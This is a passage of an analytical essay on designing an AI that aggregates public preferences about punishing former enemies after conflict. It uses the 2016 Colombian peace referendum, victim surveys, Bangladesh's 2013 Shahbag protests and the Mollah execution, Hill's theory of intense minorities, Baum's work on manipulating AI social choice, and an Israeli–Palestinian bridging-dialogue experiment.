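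Álvaro Uribe, Santos's predecessor as president, campaigned fiercely against the accord as too lenient. After the vote, No leaders demanded harsher penalties. The negotiators signed a revised accord in November, but it still let FARC leaders who confessed avoid prison. Santos sent it to Congress, which approved it without a second popular vote.

Arjona doubts that the October result showed majority support for punishment. One of the No campaign's main managers admitted in a recorded interview that the campaign had avoided discussing what was in the accord. It had tried to make people afraid and indignant, partly with false claims, such as that the accord would impose a new definition of the family. An AI that treated the No vote as an instruction to punish would be guessing what many of those voters meant.

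The No voters were also only roughly 19 percent of registered voters, because turnout was about 37 percent. The 20 punishers in the example could win a vote between punishment and supervision if all of them voted and fewer than 20 of the other 80 citizens did. Turnout would then be below 40 percent, as it was in Colombia. Majority rule prevents strength of feeling from affecting the result only if people who feel less strongly also vote.

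Some Colombians stayed at home for reasons other than indifference. Álvarez-Vanegas and colleagues note that Hurricane Matthew disrupted voting on the Caribbean coast. They also found high abstention in many remote regions that favoured the accord, where turnout had been low for years.

### How people near the fighting voted

Most of the regions where the war had been worst voted Yes. Álvarez-Vanegas and colleagues report 95 percent support in San Calixto, in the Catatumbo region near the Venezuelan border, where the FARC had a long history and some local sympathy. In more prosperous parts of the same department, where the FARC had kidnapped and extorted people, the Yes vote did not exceed 40 percent.

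In 2002, a FARC bomb killed dozens of people sheltering in a church in Bojayá, a town in the west. Father Antún Ramos said after the vote that people there had "hundreds of reasons to vote 'no'" but saw a chance to end the war. He regretted that the rest of the country had not seen it too.

Kreiman and Masullo compared the vote in up to about 1,000 municipalities with records of attacks between 1988 and 2010. The total amount of violence made no clear difference. But municipalities that had suffered more FARC attacks were more likely to vote Yes, while those that had suffered more attacks by paramilitaries, or by the criminal bands that succeeded them, were more likely to vote No. Both patterns remained when the researchers allowed for poverty, coca growing, support for Santos in 2014 and several other differences.

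Kreiman and Masullo attribute the difference to people's wish to be safe. Residents could expect peace with the FARC to protect them where the FARC had done most of the harm, but not where paramilitaries had, because the accord did not cover the armed bands that had replaced the paramilitaries. These bands opposed the peace process and might treat a local Yes vote as support for the guerrillas. Kreiman and Masullo also collected testimonies in conflict areas that fit this account.

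If they are right, the vote is a poor guide to how much punishment people wanted. A woman who hated the FARC could have voted Yes because she wanted the attacks to stop, and a man in another town could have voted No because he was afraid of the paramilitaries. An AI that inferred their views on punishment from their votes would get both wrong.

Municipal totals also cannot show how victims voted, because they combine victims' votes with those of their neighbours. A survey that Arjona and Laura García ran in May 2016 provides more direct evidence, from almost 2,000 people in 53 communities where armed groups had been present. Support for the accord was 14 percent higher where guerrillas had been than where only paramilitaries had. But victims were neither more nor less likely to support it than other residents of these areas. Respondents stated their intentions months before the vote, and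 some may have changed their minds or stayed at home.

Arjona also found that places with more massacres and displacement tended to vote Yes, while places with more kidnappings and disappearances tended to vote No. She cautions that these counts may reflect how armed groups fought in an area more than how much its people suffered. Still, an AI that deferred to "victims" might get one answer from displaced farmers and another from the families of hostages, and somebody would have to decide how much weight to give each group.

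### Whether victims are more punitive

*Victims, Nonvictims and Their Opinions on Transitional Justice* (Nussio, Rettberg and Ugarriza, 2015) reports a survey of a representative sample of 1,843 Colombians, 315 of whom were victims of the conflict. The survey covered punishing perpetrators, remembering abuses, seeking the truth and receiving reparations. It found almost no statistically significant differences between the views of victims and non-victims.

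With groups of this size, a difference of less than about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question would usually not be statistically significant. Victims could therefore have been slightly harsher or milder than other people without the survey detecting it, though it would very likely have detected a large difference.

Nussio and colleagues suggest several explanations. Victims may recover better than others expect, or they may give interviewers the answers they think are acceptable. The long war may have affected almost everyone, or victims may live so close to perpetrators that they see them differently. Which explanation is correct matters to anyone designing an AI. If victims hide their anger from interviewers, a system that collects preferences through interviews will miss it too. If the war has hardened everyone, victims and non-victims can agree and still both be harsh.

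JusticeInfo.net's *Colombia* (2025) describes some evidence of this harshness from two surveys, taken five years apart, by the political scientists Sandra Botero and Juan Carlos Rodríguez Raga. They asked more than 1,500 Colombians about an imaginary person guilty of homicide who had received house arrest and was helping to clear landmines. In both surveys, more people preferred a prison sentence than preferred this lighter penalty, which also benefited others. If victims share the general view, deferring to them in such a country will produce about as much punishment as asking everybody.

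Kreiman and Masullo summarise mixed findings from other conflicts. Two studies of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict found that people who had experienced violence were less willing to compromise. In Northern Ireland, people with bad experiences of the Troubles, the decades of violence over whether the region should stay in the United Kingdom, were less forgiving. But among refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan, those directly affected by the violence were less supportive of harsh punishment and more likely to believe that peace was possible. A study of the North Caucasus found that experiencing violence personally made people less forgiving, while living near badly hit communities made them more forgiving.

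The finding from Darfur is partly about punishment, the Northern Irish one is about forgiveness, and the Israeli–Palestinian ones are about compromise. These attitudes don't always go together, since a person can refuse to forgive a guerrilla and still vote to end the war.

The conflicts also differ in who suffers if the fighting goes on. Many Colombians whom the guerrillas had attacked lived where the fighting would have continued, so another ten years of war would have put them in danger again. Israelis whose families have suffered an attack usually live some distance from where the army responds. A hard line probably endangers them less than it would endanger villagers in Catatumbo, which may be one reason why violence has hardened attitudes in Israel but not in Colombia.

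American crime victims seem to favor leniency in surveys. The Alliance for Safety and Justice, which advocates for criminal justice reform, commissioned national surveys in 2016 and 2022. *Crime Survivors Speak 2022* reports the second, which covered 1,537 people who had been victims of crime in the previous ten years. By nearly two to one, they wanted the justice system to focus more on rehabilitating offenders than on punishing them. Six in ten preferred shorter sentences and more spending on prevention and rehabilitation to keeping people in prison for as long as possible. The group reports majorities for these views even among victims of the most serious crimes, such as rape or the murder of a relative.

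These results come from a group with an interest in them, and the wording of the question may have influenced the answers. Someone who favours long but limited sentences has no suitable option when the choice is between shorter sentences and imprisonment "for as long as possible". The victims' answers also cannot show that victims are milder than other people, because that would require a comparison with non-victims. The Alliance for Safety and Justice counted people who had lost only property as victims, which is why 64 percent of the people it contacted qualified. A group that large is likely to have views similar to those of the general public.

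Kreiman and Masullo note that other studies have consistently found victims of crime more supportive of "iron fist" policies. They suggest that their own findings differ because many supporters of harsh anti-crime measures live away from the worst of the violence and are therefore less exposed to retaliation.

A designer therefore cannot assume that giving victims extra votes will make an AI either more or less punitive. The Colombian survey is the best of this evidence on punishment after a civil war, and it suggests that the extra votes would change little. Its results may not hold after a war with a different enemy, or for victims of a different kind of violence.

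### What victims said about the peace court's first sentences

The accord created a special court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP in Spanish). In September 2025 it convicted seven former FARC leaders of more than 21,000 kidnappings. Two days later it convicted 12 former members of the army for their part in killing 135 civilians, whom soldiers had passed off as guerrillas killed in combat. All 19 had admitted responsibility and helped establish the truth, according to the United Nations' *Misión de Verificación de las Naciones Unidas en Colombia* (2025).

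The FARC leaders received eight-year sentences, the maximum for people who confess, and will serve none of that time in prison. They have to help search for the missing, teach people about the danger of landmines and support memorials to kidnapping victims. People who deny their crimes and lose at trial can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Íngrid Betancourt, a former presidential candidate whom the FARC held for more than six years, said the ruling humiliated her. She and other victims planned to challenge it before international bodies, according to AFP's *Colombian judge says FARC victims' dismay over light sentences 'understandable'* (2025). Many kidnapping victims had opposed the accord itself as too lenient, according to *Colombian FARC leaders ordered to make reparations for over 21,000 kidnappings*.

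Some complaints were instead about missing detail. A commentator at Latinoamérica 21 wrote that many people found too little detail in the ruling, and that victims had expected to learn how and when the former commanders would make amends. JusticeInfo.net pointed out that the judges had never defined the area where the FARC leaders would have to stay, although the accord required them to. The court's appeals judges set out to clarify the "vague" judgment in July 2026 (Bermúdez Liévano, *Colombia*, 2026). The court's first two sentences became final that month (El Espectador, *La JEP deja en firme sus dos primeras sentencias de secuestros*, 2026).

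The FARC leaders began serving their sentences in September 2026. They face five to eight years of restricted movement and electronic monitoring, according to *JEP pone en marcha sanción contra exjefes de las Farc* (Eraso, 2026). Their first project is a search for missing people in Pitalito, Huila. *La prueba de fuego de la JEP* (Mesa Loaiza, 2026) reports that the sentence has divided victims.

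Consuelo González, a former FARC hostage who lives in the area, had questions for the FARC's last commander, Rodrigo Londoño, when the court brought him to the Pitalito cemetery. She wanted to ask about several people whom the guerrillas had kidnapped and killed, and whose bodies had never been returned. The court did not let him talk to victims or the press. González told Semana that answers would have been repentance, and that the rest was show and theatre (*Es un show y teatro*, 2026).

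González may also want Londoño in prison, but she did not ask for that here. A longer sentence would not help those families find the bodies, and it might give him less reason to talk. An AI that sorted reactions into "too lenient" and "acceptable" would probably group her with Betancourt, and the government might respond with more punishment but no more information. The system would need to record what each victim wants, as well as whether she is satisfied.

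### Victims and the people who speak for them

Semana's headline referred to "victims" rejecting the sentence, but the only victim its story quoted was González. Colombia One's *Restorative Justice in Colombia* described the anger of victims' families and quoted an unnamed representative in Bogotá, who said it was "as if our suffering has been discounted". An AI that relied on such reports to learn what victims want would mostly learn what a few prominent people and spokespeople had said.

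Organisations sometimes explicitly claim to speak for victims. The Rio Times quotes the Defense of Innocents Foundation, a group of former FARC hostages from the Valle del Cauca region. "On behalf of the victims we represent", the foundation expressed deep disappointment with a decision by the peace court and said the full truth had not come out. The foundation may well have represented its members accurately, but victims who join such a group may differ from those who do not, and its leaders may differ from its members.

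Victims' organisations can be more lenient than victims as well as harsher. The Alliance for Safety and Justice runs a membership programme for crime survivors, which has more than 80,000 members, and uses their stories to argue for less imprisonment. It would be as careless for a government to trust the Alliance to speak for all victims as to trust a group campaigning for longer sentences.

Suppose that 20 of the 100 citizens in the example electorate are victims, close to the 17 percent in the Colombian survey, and that their views are typical. Eight of them favour leniency, eight favour supervision and four favour punishment. If the government gives each victim five votes, the victims have 100 votes and the other 80 citizens have 80.

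| First choices when | Leniency | Supervision | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims have one vote each and cast it themselves | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Victims have five votes each and cast them themselves | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Victims have one vote each and a punitive organisation casts them all | 32% | 32% | 36% |
| Victims have five votes each and a punitive organisation casts them all | 18% | 18% | 64% |

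If the victims cast the extra votes themselves, the outcome doesn't change, because victims want the same things in the same proportions as everyone else. Punishment stays at 20 percent of first choices, and supervision still beats it by 144 votes to 36.

If a punitive organisation casts all 100 of the victims' votes, punishment gets 116 of the 180 votes, a majority, even though 16 of the 20 victims oppose it. If the organisation cast only one vote per victim, punishment would win only under a rule that picks the option with the most first choices, and it would lose to supervision by 64 to 36 in a direct vote. Punishment reaches a majority once each victim has more than 2.4 votes.

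If each victim has five votes, the organisation needs to speak for only 14 of the 20 victims, provided that the other six have typical views. If a lenient organisation cast all the victims' votes, leniency would get 73 percent, and the organisation would override the four victims who want punishment and the eight who want supervision.

Applying the stakes principle to the prisoners would limit the damage. If the 30 former enemies also have five votes each, punishment falls to 35 percent of first choices and leniency wins with 55 percent, even if the punitive organisation still casts all the victims' votes. Two votes each would be enough to stop punishment from beating either alternative. With one vote each, punishment would win by 116 votes to 94.

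That protection is unavailable if the winning side refuses to let its prisoners vote, but that side could still let each victim cast her own votes. Camilo Suárez, one of the judges who sentenced the FARC leaders, told AFP that about 4,300 kidnapping victims had registered with the court and that listening to each of them was "almost impossible". That is probably true for a court with a handful of judges. But the AI platform that the United Nations has used for consultations takes up to 1,000 people at a time, so five sessions could collect answers from everyone on the list who wanted to respond.

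Some victims would not want to take part, or would be afraid to, and a random sample could miss the few with unusual losses. Victims' organisations can help by finding people, protecting them, paying for lawyers and explaining the choices. They can do all of this without voting on victims' behalf.

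## The 2013 Shahbag protests and responsiveness to vocal groups

In February 2013, protesters in Bangladesh demanded that victims of war crimes have a right of appeal. By the end of the year, the government had executed a man whom a court had sentenced to life in prison. Pollsters surveyed the public at the time, so researchers can compare the protesters' demands with what other people wanted.

Bangladesh won independence from Pakistan in a 1971 war. The BBC's *Bangladesh protests trigger changes to war crimes law* cites official estimates that more than three million people died. The Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami had opposed independence, and some of its members were accused of helping Pakistani forces commit atrocities. In 2010 Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina of the Awami League created the International Crimes Tribunal, a domestic court despite its name, to try such cases.

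On 5 February 2013 the tribunal convicted Abdul Quader Mollah, a leading member of Jamaat, on five of six counts, including murder and rape, and sentenced him to life in prison. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2013) describes the outrage at the sentence among officials, members of the ruling party and parts of the public. Tens of thousands of people gathered at Shahbag, a busy intersection in the capital, Dhaka, to demand his execution.

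The law allowed a convicted person to appeal against his sentence but allowed the government to appeal only against an acquittal. On 17 February parliament let the government appeal against sentences too, and applied the change to Mollah's case. The crowd at Shahbag cheered. On 17 September the Supreme Court changed his sentence to death, and the government executed him in December. On the day of the execution, Amnesty International said that it "should never have happened" and could lead to more violence.

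### The legal objection and the protesters' case

Human Rights Watch objected that parliament had changed the rules after Mollah's trial had ended, though it took no position on his guilt. Bangladesh had joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which forbids a state to try or punish someone again for an offence after a final conviction. Human Rights Watch argued that if governments could apply new laws to old trials, they would keep amending the law whenever they disliked a verdict. News media had also reported that Hasina said she would talk to the judges and persuade them to consider the protesters' feelings. Human Rights Watch worried that judges in other cases would be afraid to impose any sentence but death.

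The Supreme Court heard from seven outside legal advisers before it rejected the objection. It ruled that parliament may apply a change in procedure to past cases if the change creates no new offence and does not increase the punishment. The maximum penalty for Mollah's crimes had always been death. M Sanjeeb Hossain defended the ruling at a 2017 workshop, summarised in the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's *A Review of 'The Supreme Court of Bangladesh after Shahbag'*. Catherine O'Regan, the main discussant, doubted that the ruling was consistent with the rule of law and stressed the right to a fair trial. The court's distinction between procedure and punishment is hard to accept in this case, because the change in procedure allowed Mollah's prison sentence to be replaced with a death sentence.

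The protesters thought the old law was the unfair one, because it let a man convicted of murder challenge his sentence but gave his victims' families no way to do so. "Now we are again becoming victims… of inadequate laws", the filmmaker Hasib Nomanee told The Daily Star in *Demand for victims' right to appeal*. He wanted parliament to let the victims' side appeal against the "inadequacy of sentence". Hossain traced the anger at Shahbag to four decades in which nobody had punished the perpetrators. O'Regan accepted that Bangladeshi courts routinely sentence murderers to death, so the protesters could argue that Mollah had received special treatment.

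Some protesters also wanted the law to forbid presidential pardons for anyone the tribunal convicted. They seem to have expected a later government to free Mollah. A few might have accepted a life sentence that nobody could cut short, but a system that only counted demands for death would not have detected this.

*Unraveling Bangladesh's ICT and the Shahbag Protests* (Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, 2013) reports that many of the most enthusiastic protesters were born well after the war. Their demand, like the demands of organisations that speak for victims in Colombia, is weak evidence of what most victims wanted.

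### Whether the protesters were a minority

The best evidence is a poll the firm Org-Quest conducted for the newspaper Prothom Alo between 8 and 15 February 2013, at the height of the protests. Interviewers telephoned 3,000 people, 86 percent of whom knew about the ruling. The newspaper never published the results, apparently because it considered them too sensitive, but the blog post *Politics and the Molla execution* (2013) reports them.

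| What people who knew about the ruling considered fair | Share |
|---|---|
| Death | 43% |
| Life in prison, as the tribunal had decided | 40% |
| A lighter sentence | 6% |
| Acquittal | 9% |
| No answer | 2% |

People who wanted Mollah dead were therefore a minority, but their share was more than twice that of the punishers in the example electorate. More people favoured death than any other outcome, although its lead over life in prison was small enough to be due to chance. Death might well have won under a rule that picks the option with the most first choices. In a direct vote between death and life in prison, life would have won by 55 to 43 if everyone who wanted a lighter outcome had supported it.

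Support for hanging was also higher among urban residents (63 percent) than rural residents (37 percent). Most people around the protesters in Dhaka probably agreed with them, so a politician who judged public opinion from the capital's streets would have overestimated national support. The poll may have overestimated it too, since a telephone survey misses people without phones, who were probably poorer and more rural.

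In April 2013 the polling firm Nielsen interviewed 2,510 randomly selected people in person. Among those who knew about the trials, 86 percent wanted them to proceed, but 63 percent considered them unfair. *Support for war crimes trials* (2014) points out that nobody asked why. Some may have meant that the trials were unfair to the accused, and others that the tribunal was too lenient.

Nielsen also asked people who had heard of the Shahbag protests what most of their friends and family thought of them. Thirty-one percent said they were in favour, and 51 percent said they were against. These answers make it unlikely that the crowd spoke for a clear national majority, though people often misjudge the views of those around them, and someone could dislike the protests and still want Mollah executed.

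Support for the trials was broad and lasting. In a poll that September, 80 percent agreed that the state should try and punish war criminals, although 59 percent thought the process was not appropriate. Approval of the death penalty may have been more temporary. An opinion piece from Asia News Network, *Why Bangladesh should end the death penalty*, cites values surveys from 2017 to 2020 in which about 15 percent of Bangladeshis approved of it. Those surveys asked about the death penalty in general, and people who oppose it in general sometimes support it for someone they hate.

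### What the governing party stood to gain

The Awami League had its own reasons to give the protesters what they wanted. Jamaat was an ally of the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), the Awami League's main rival. Eight of the accused were Jamaat leaders and two belonged to the BNP. The February amendment also let the tribunal prosecute political parties, and the law minister said that a party found guilty could be banned. So the government used a protest about one man's sentence to gain legal power against an opposition party, though the protesters had asked for that too.

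Opinion on the protests followed party lines. In the April poll, 60 percent of Awami League supporters backed them and 71 percent of BNP supporters opposed them. *Politics and the Molla execution* argued that hanging Mollah would win the governing Awami League few new votes and might put some people off, but that sparing him would probably hurt the party more because its own supporters would be furious.

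The government also knew roughly what the rest of the public thought. Nielsen's client, Democracy International, gave the results to the four main parties after each survey. Months before the execution, the Awami League had therefore received results suggesting that more people opposed the Shahbag movement than supported it.

Polls showed no surge in support for the Awami League. Its share was the same in January and April 2013 and had risen only slightly, to 32 percent, by July. The BNP's share rose from 32 to 43 percent between January and July. Much else happened in those months, including fuel price rises, and the Awami League might have done worse if it had ignored the protesters. The January 2014 election did not settle the question, because the BNP boycotted it.

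Jamaat's supporters also cared intensely, and they held strikes and fought the police. Human Rights Watch reported that more than 150 people died in two major episodes of street violence from February to early May. Both sides were willing to take risks for their cause, but the government was willing to listen only to the Shahbag protesters, so strength of feeling alone does not explain why they succeeded.

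### The same tribunal since 2024

Student-led protests drove Hasina from power in August 2024, after a crackdown in which about 1,400 people died, mostly protesters shot by security forces. She fled to India. In May 2025 a new crowd blocked roads at Shahbag. The protesters' demands included a ban on the Awami League and a legal change to let the tribunal try the party, according to Prothom Alo's *Shahbagh blockade continues, Hasnat urges not to block highways* (2025). Jamaat was among the groups calling for the ban. The interim government banned the party's activities and amended the law, as DW (2025) reported.

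That November the tribunal sentenced Hasina to death in her absence. Human Rights Watch's *Bangladesh* (2025) objected that she had no lawyer of her own choosing and that her government-appointed lawyer called no witnesses. In September 2026 the tribunal sentenced seven more Awami League leaders to death in their absence (The Pioneer, *Bangladesh tribunal sentences seven senior Awami League leaders to death*, 2026). Jeong Seung-pil (2026), a reporter for the South Korean outlet iNews24, put the total at 68 convictions and 22 death sentences, with only four of the 22 in custody.

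In October, a Bangladesh court also sentenced the party official Mahbubul Alam Hanif to death, according to IANS's *Bangladesh court sentences Awami League leader to death* (2026). Hasina's extradition was still stalled in November, bdnews24.com reported in *Appeal unheard, extradition stuck a year after Sheikh Hasina's death sentence* (2026).

The killings of 2024 would have warranted trials regardless of what happened in 2013. But Hasina's party is now on trial in the court it created, after another crowd at the same intersection got the law changed. The Georgetown essay warned in 2013 that a change of government might bring "ugly retaliations". A winning side that designs an AI to give extra weight to its angriest supporters takes a similar risk, because another side may later control the system.

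### Why politicians side with people who care more

In *Frustrated Majorities*, the political scientist Seth Hill (2022) argues that politicians sometimes side with an intense minority over a majority because they can be more certain of winning the minority's votes. People who care less about an issue may vote on something else, such as party loyalty or a candidate's personality, so a politician gains little by giving them what they want on that issue.

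Suppose a candidate in the example electorate is deciding whether to promise supervision or punishment. Eighty citizens prefer supervision, but only one in ten of them will let this issue decide their vote. Twenty prefer punishment, and half of them will vote on the issue. By promising punishment, the candidate wins 10 votes and loses 8. The promise gains more votes than it loses whenever those who prefer punishment are more than four times as likely to vote on the issue as those who prefer supervision.

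A much smaller difference would have been enough in Bangladesh, where 43 percent favored death for Mollah and 55 percent opposed it. Those in favor needed to be only about 1.3 times as likely as those opposed to let his fate decide their vote.

Candidates cannot see directly how much voters care, so in Hill's theory voters show them by doing something that takes time, effort or money, such as volunteering, donating or speaking out. Two weeks in the streets is a convincing signal, since few people who were indifferent to Mollah would have stayed that long. In *Sketching a Theory of Intensity and Electoral Competition*, a chapter of the book, Hill adopts six assumptions that rule out the existing explanations for defeated majorities, to show that intensity and competition for votes are enough on their own to produce such defeats.

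Hill's evidence comes from American politics. One chapter covers embryonic stem cell research and measures intensity by whether people agree or disagree "strongly". Others look at costly actions, or at which issues people call the most important problem. Goidel, Davis and Gåddie (2023) reviewed the book and found that these chapters support the theory, but they questioned how widely the theory applies.

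They doubt Hill's assumption that candidates know what voters want and are unsure only about how much they want it. Candidates often misjudge what voters want. They may infer it from the same emails and visits they use to judge who cares, and so mistake a vocal group for a majority. The Awami League had polls to correct this error, at least after the first few weeks, so Hill's assumption fits Bangladesh better than many other cases.

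Goidel and colleagues also ask whether the theory can predict when a minority will win, or can only explain it afterwards. It is hard to compare the effort of sending an email with the expense of a donation, and some people lack the time or money for either. Protests can also turn violent and damage their own cause. The Bangladesh case raises all of these problems. Nobody measured how strongly each side felt before the government acted, so the case is consistent with Hill's theory but does not test it.

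In Hill's model, voters as a whole are better off when candidates respond to intense minorities instead of apathetic majorities. The utilitarian sum rests on the same reasoning, and the objections to it also apply here when the minority wants someone else punished.

### When an AI learns from volunteers

An AI can end up favouring a vocal group even if it isn't seeking votes. Suppose the government in the scenario invites all 100 citizens to send the system a message about the prisoners. One in ten of the 80 non-punishers responds, sending 8 messages in total. The punishers, who are a fifth of the citizens, are five times as likely to respond, so half of them send messages. Those 10 messages are 56 percent of the total.

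| How likely a punisher is to respond, compared with other citizens | Punishers' share of the messages |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 20% |
| Twice as likely | 33% |
| Four times as likely | 50% |
| Five times as likely | 56% |
| Ten times as likely | 71% |

If the system treats the messages as votes, punishment wins once the ratio passes four. The threshold is the same for the candidate, but she would know she was siding with a minority. A system that has only the messages would report that most of the public wants punishment. This is the error Goidel and colleagues attribute to politicians, with no poll to correct it. Extra labels in model training have a similar effect, but limiting the number of messages per person would not help here, because each punisher has sent only one.

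Collecting more messages would not help either. In February 2013 the news site bdnews24.com asked its readers whether they agreed with Hasina that Jamaat had no right to be part of politics. *Readers favour Jamaat ban* reports that 85 percent of 7,917 people on the English site and 90 percent of 19,732 on the Bengali site agreed. A random sample of that size would be accurate to within a percentage point, but these readers chose to take part, and the question mentioned a "countrywide demand" for a ban.

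The true figure may also have been high. Dhaka Tribune's *Most people want war crimes trials to continue, Jamaat banned* (2016) reports a later opinion poll that found majority support for a ban. But nobody could have told from the reader polls alone whether they were right. The 2016 poll also shows that a popular cause may matter little to most of its supporters. Nearly 80 percent wanted the trials to continue, but only 8.6 percent called them the government's top priority.

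Organisers can try to avoid the problem by inviting people at random, but this works only if most of them accept. Suppose they invite 1,000 citizens, of whom 200 are punishers. If half of the punishers and a tenth of the others accept, punishers again make up 56 percent of the participants. Paying people to take part would help by attracting those who care less. If 60 percent of the punishers and 40 percent of the others accepted, the punishers' share would fall to 27 percent.

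Another remedy is to weight the answers, as pollsters often do so that young people or villagers count in proportion to their numbers. But weighting by age does not correct for punishers being more likely to respond at every age. To correct for that, the designer would need to know how many punishers there are in the whole population. That takes a good survey, and with one she would hardly need the messages to learn what the public wants.

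The messages still show who cares enough to write, which a random sample does not. They will show this less reliably as writing becomes easier. Hill's theory depends on political action requiring some sacrifice, and a person can now have a language model write a hundred letters that sound heartfelt in the time it once took to write one.

The former enemies care most. If all 30 could respond, and were as likely to do so as the punishers, punishers would send only 30 percent of the messages and supporters of leniency 58 percent. But people in their enemies' power have good reason to keep quiet. Human Rights Watch heard from reliable sources in 2013 that some defence witnesses had decided not to appear before the tribunal because they feared reprisals. If the prisoners are no more likely to respond than ordinary citizens, punishers send 48 percent of the messages, more than the supporters of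 either alternative. A designer who treats silence as indifference will therefore underestimate how much the prisoners care, even though they have the most to lose.

### Choosing a method to suit the result

Uneven participation can happen without anyone planning it. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers what people might do on purpose if they knew an AI would follow the combined values of society. He identifies three things they could try to change: who counts as a member of society, how the system measures those people's values, and how it combines them. They could influence the designers' decisions in advance or act on the population afterwards. A designer might count only her allies or ask loaded questions. An outsider might hack the system, frighten rivals away or, in the extreme case, kill them.

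Some of these abuses would be hard to spot because, as Baum points out, there are several ethically defensible ways to make each decision. A designer can work out which one will produce the result she already wants and then defend it on principle. The February 2013 poll suggests how easy this would be. Someone who wanted Mollah dead could have proposed choosing the option with the most first choices, or consulting residents of the cities, where most of the protests took place, while someone who wanted him to live could have proposed a direct vote between the two sentences, or a national sample. None of these proposals is absurd, and the choice among them could have decided whether he lived.

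The designer also cannot avoid choosing a method by asking the public which one to use. She would first have to decide whom to ask and how to combine their answers, which Baum considers circular.

In Baum's most alarming example, one country kills the people of another so that an AI will follow the survivors' values. Harsh treatment of former enemies could have a similar but milder effect. If all 30 former enemies in the example electorate vote, leniency beats supervision by 70 to 60, but if the side that won the conflict has executed 11 of them, supervision wins by 60 to 59. An AI that consulted everyone still alive would then recommend a harsher policy for the remaining 19, partly because the executions had removed people who would have objected.

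Baum illustrates these dangers with voter suppression, gerrymandering and genocide. These examples are good evidence that people manipulate collective decisions when the stakes are high, but they don't show how often people would manipulate an AI. As Baum acknowledges, few AI systems of this kind exist, and people use them mainly for research.

Baum's definition of manipulation is also very broad, covering any action that shifts society's combined values in a direction the person taking it wants. This includes teaching ethics and campaigning for women's right to vote. The Shahbag protests would probably count if an AI were following Bangladeshi opinion, but that would not make them wrong. Baum therefore wants a separate standard for telling good manipulation from bad. He suggests that an action may be good if the existing democratic process supports it, if it improves how society counts or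 combines people's values, or if it is good according to an independent ethical theory.

These tests give different results for the Mollah amendment. An elected parliament approved it, so it passes the first. The protesters could argue that it passes the second, because it gave the victims' side a right that previously only the convicted had. It fails the third under any theory that forbids a state to change the rules after a trial in order to execute the defendant. Baum offers the tests as a starting point and does not rank them, so a designer would have to decide whether a popular and lawful demand for someone's death can ever override that person's right to a fair trial.

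## Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders and rules that require support from both sides

A crowd can win over its own government without persuading anyone on the other side. A bridging rule makes it harder to succeed that way because it favours options that opposed groups both support over options with the most total support. Enthusiasm in one group therefore cannot make up for rejection by another.

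In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt to use such a rule during the war in Gaza. Between April and July 2024, they worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace (ALLMEP), whose member organisations do peace work in the region, and looked for demands that Israelis and Palestinians could make together. More than 100 people took part, in three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza.

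Each group first held its own online dialogue, partly to establish what it would not accept from the other side and what it would not do itself. The Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza said they would not accept calls for forced displacement. The Israeli Jews had already said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians. The organisers shared results like these to build trust before a joint dialogue with about 120 people.

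### From single answers to joint demands

In the joint dialogue, participants anonymously answered open questions in Hebrew, Arabic or English and voted on one another's answers, with software translating as they went. Nobody could vote on every answer, so an algorithm estimated the missing votes from the votes people had cast. The team picked the answers that seemed to have support in every group, and a language model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series condensed them into short statements. Native speakers checked the wording, and reviewers from each side had to accept the statements.

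Everyone then voted on every statement, and this time the team counted only real votes. So a biased summary or a bad estimate could not have made an unpopular statement look popular, though it could still have kept a good idea off the final list.

The team scored each statement by calculating the share of each of the three groups that agreed or strongly agreed with it, then taking the lowest share. If 95 percent of each of two groups agreed and 60 percent of the third, the score would be 60 percent. Group size does not affect the score. The organisers wanted this because they expected uneven attendance and did not want to turn anyone away.

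Five demands to world leaders scored between 90 and 94 percent. Participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first, and it scored 92 percent. Five messages to people in the region scored between 84 and 96 percent. Recognising both peoples' right to self-determination scored highest, and demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion scored lowest.

These are high scores for a joint exercise in the middle of a war, but Konya and colleagues caution that people agree more easily on bland or abstract statements than on specific ones. Another of the demands, to recognise both sides' trauma, commits nobody to much. None of the ten statements covers what should happen to people who killed civilians or ordered others to. The organisers published only a selection of their results, and those don't show whether the method would find agreement on the question the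 AI faces in the post-war scenario.

### The people who were missing

The participants had all chosen to work for peace. In each of the three groups, more than 92 percent rated "peace and human life" as the key value, according to ALLMEP (2024). The experiment shows that a bridging rule can find agreement among people who already share many aims. It doesn't show how the rule works when some participants want the other side to suffer, because no committed punitive group was present.

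Such people could have greatly changed the scores. If a fifth of any one group had wanted the war to continue, the ceasefire demand could not have scored more than 80 percent. If the organisers had treated those people as a fourth group, the demand would have scored close to zero.

ALLMEP's *AI Pulse* describes a later dialogue and poll with about 500 civil society leaders, and separate polls of representative samples of the Israeli and Palestinian publics. A dialogue between the two publics remains a goal. Konya and colleagues suggest that a diverse group could write the statements and pollsters could then put them to a representative sample by telephone and in person. That would include punitive people in the final vote, but not in the discussion.

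### The lowest approval in the example electorate

Suppose everyone in the example electorate approves of their first two choices, and each treatment's score is its lowest level of approval in any group. The scores then depend on which sets of people count as groups.

| Groups | Leniency | Supervision | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victors; former enemies | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Punishers; other victors | 0% | 100% | 0% |
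| Punishers; other victors; former enemies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two equal regions of the winning side, with ten punishers in each | 80% | 100% | 20% |

Supervision wins every time because it is nobody's last choice. It wins even when the former enemies take part, although majority rule would then choose leniency. The intensity of the punishers' preferences (k) has no effect because approvals don't measure how strongly anyone feels.

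Former enemies who count as a group can block punishment even if every victor wants it, but punishers who count as a group can also block leniency. Adding the former enemies as a third group does not take that power away. A single punisher would have as much power as twenty if the designer put her in a group by herself.

The choice of groups matters more if the government rules out supervision, perhaps because it has too few officials to check on anyone. If the groups are victors and former enemies, leniency then beats punishment by 80 percent to 0. If they are punishers and other victors, both options score 0 and the rule doesn't select either. The prisoners then stay where they are, probably in custody, so a punitive minority may be able to keep them there by blocking release, even if nobody else approves of punishment.

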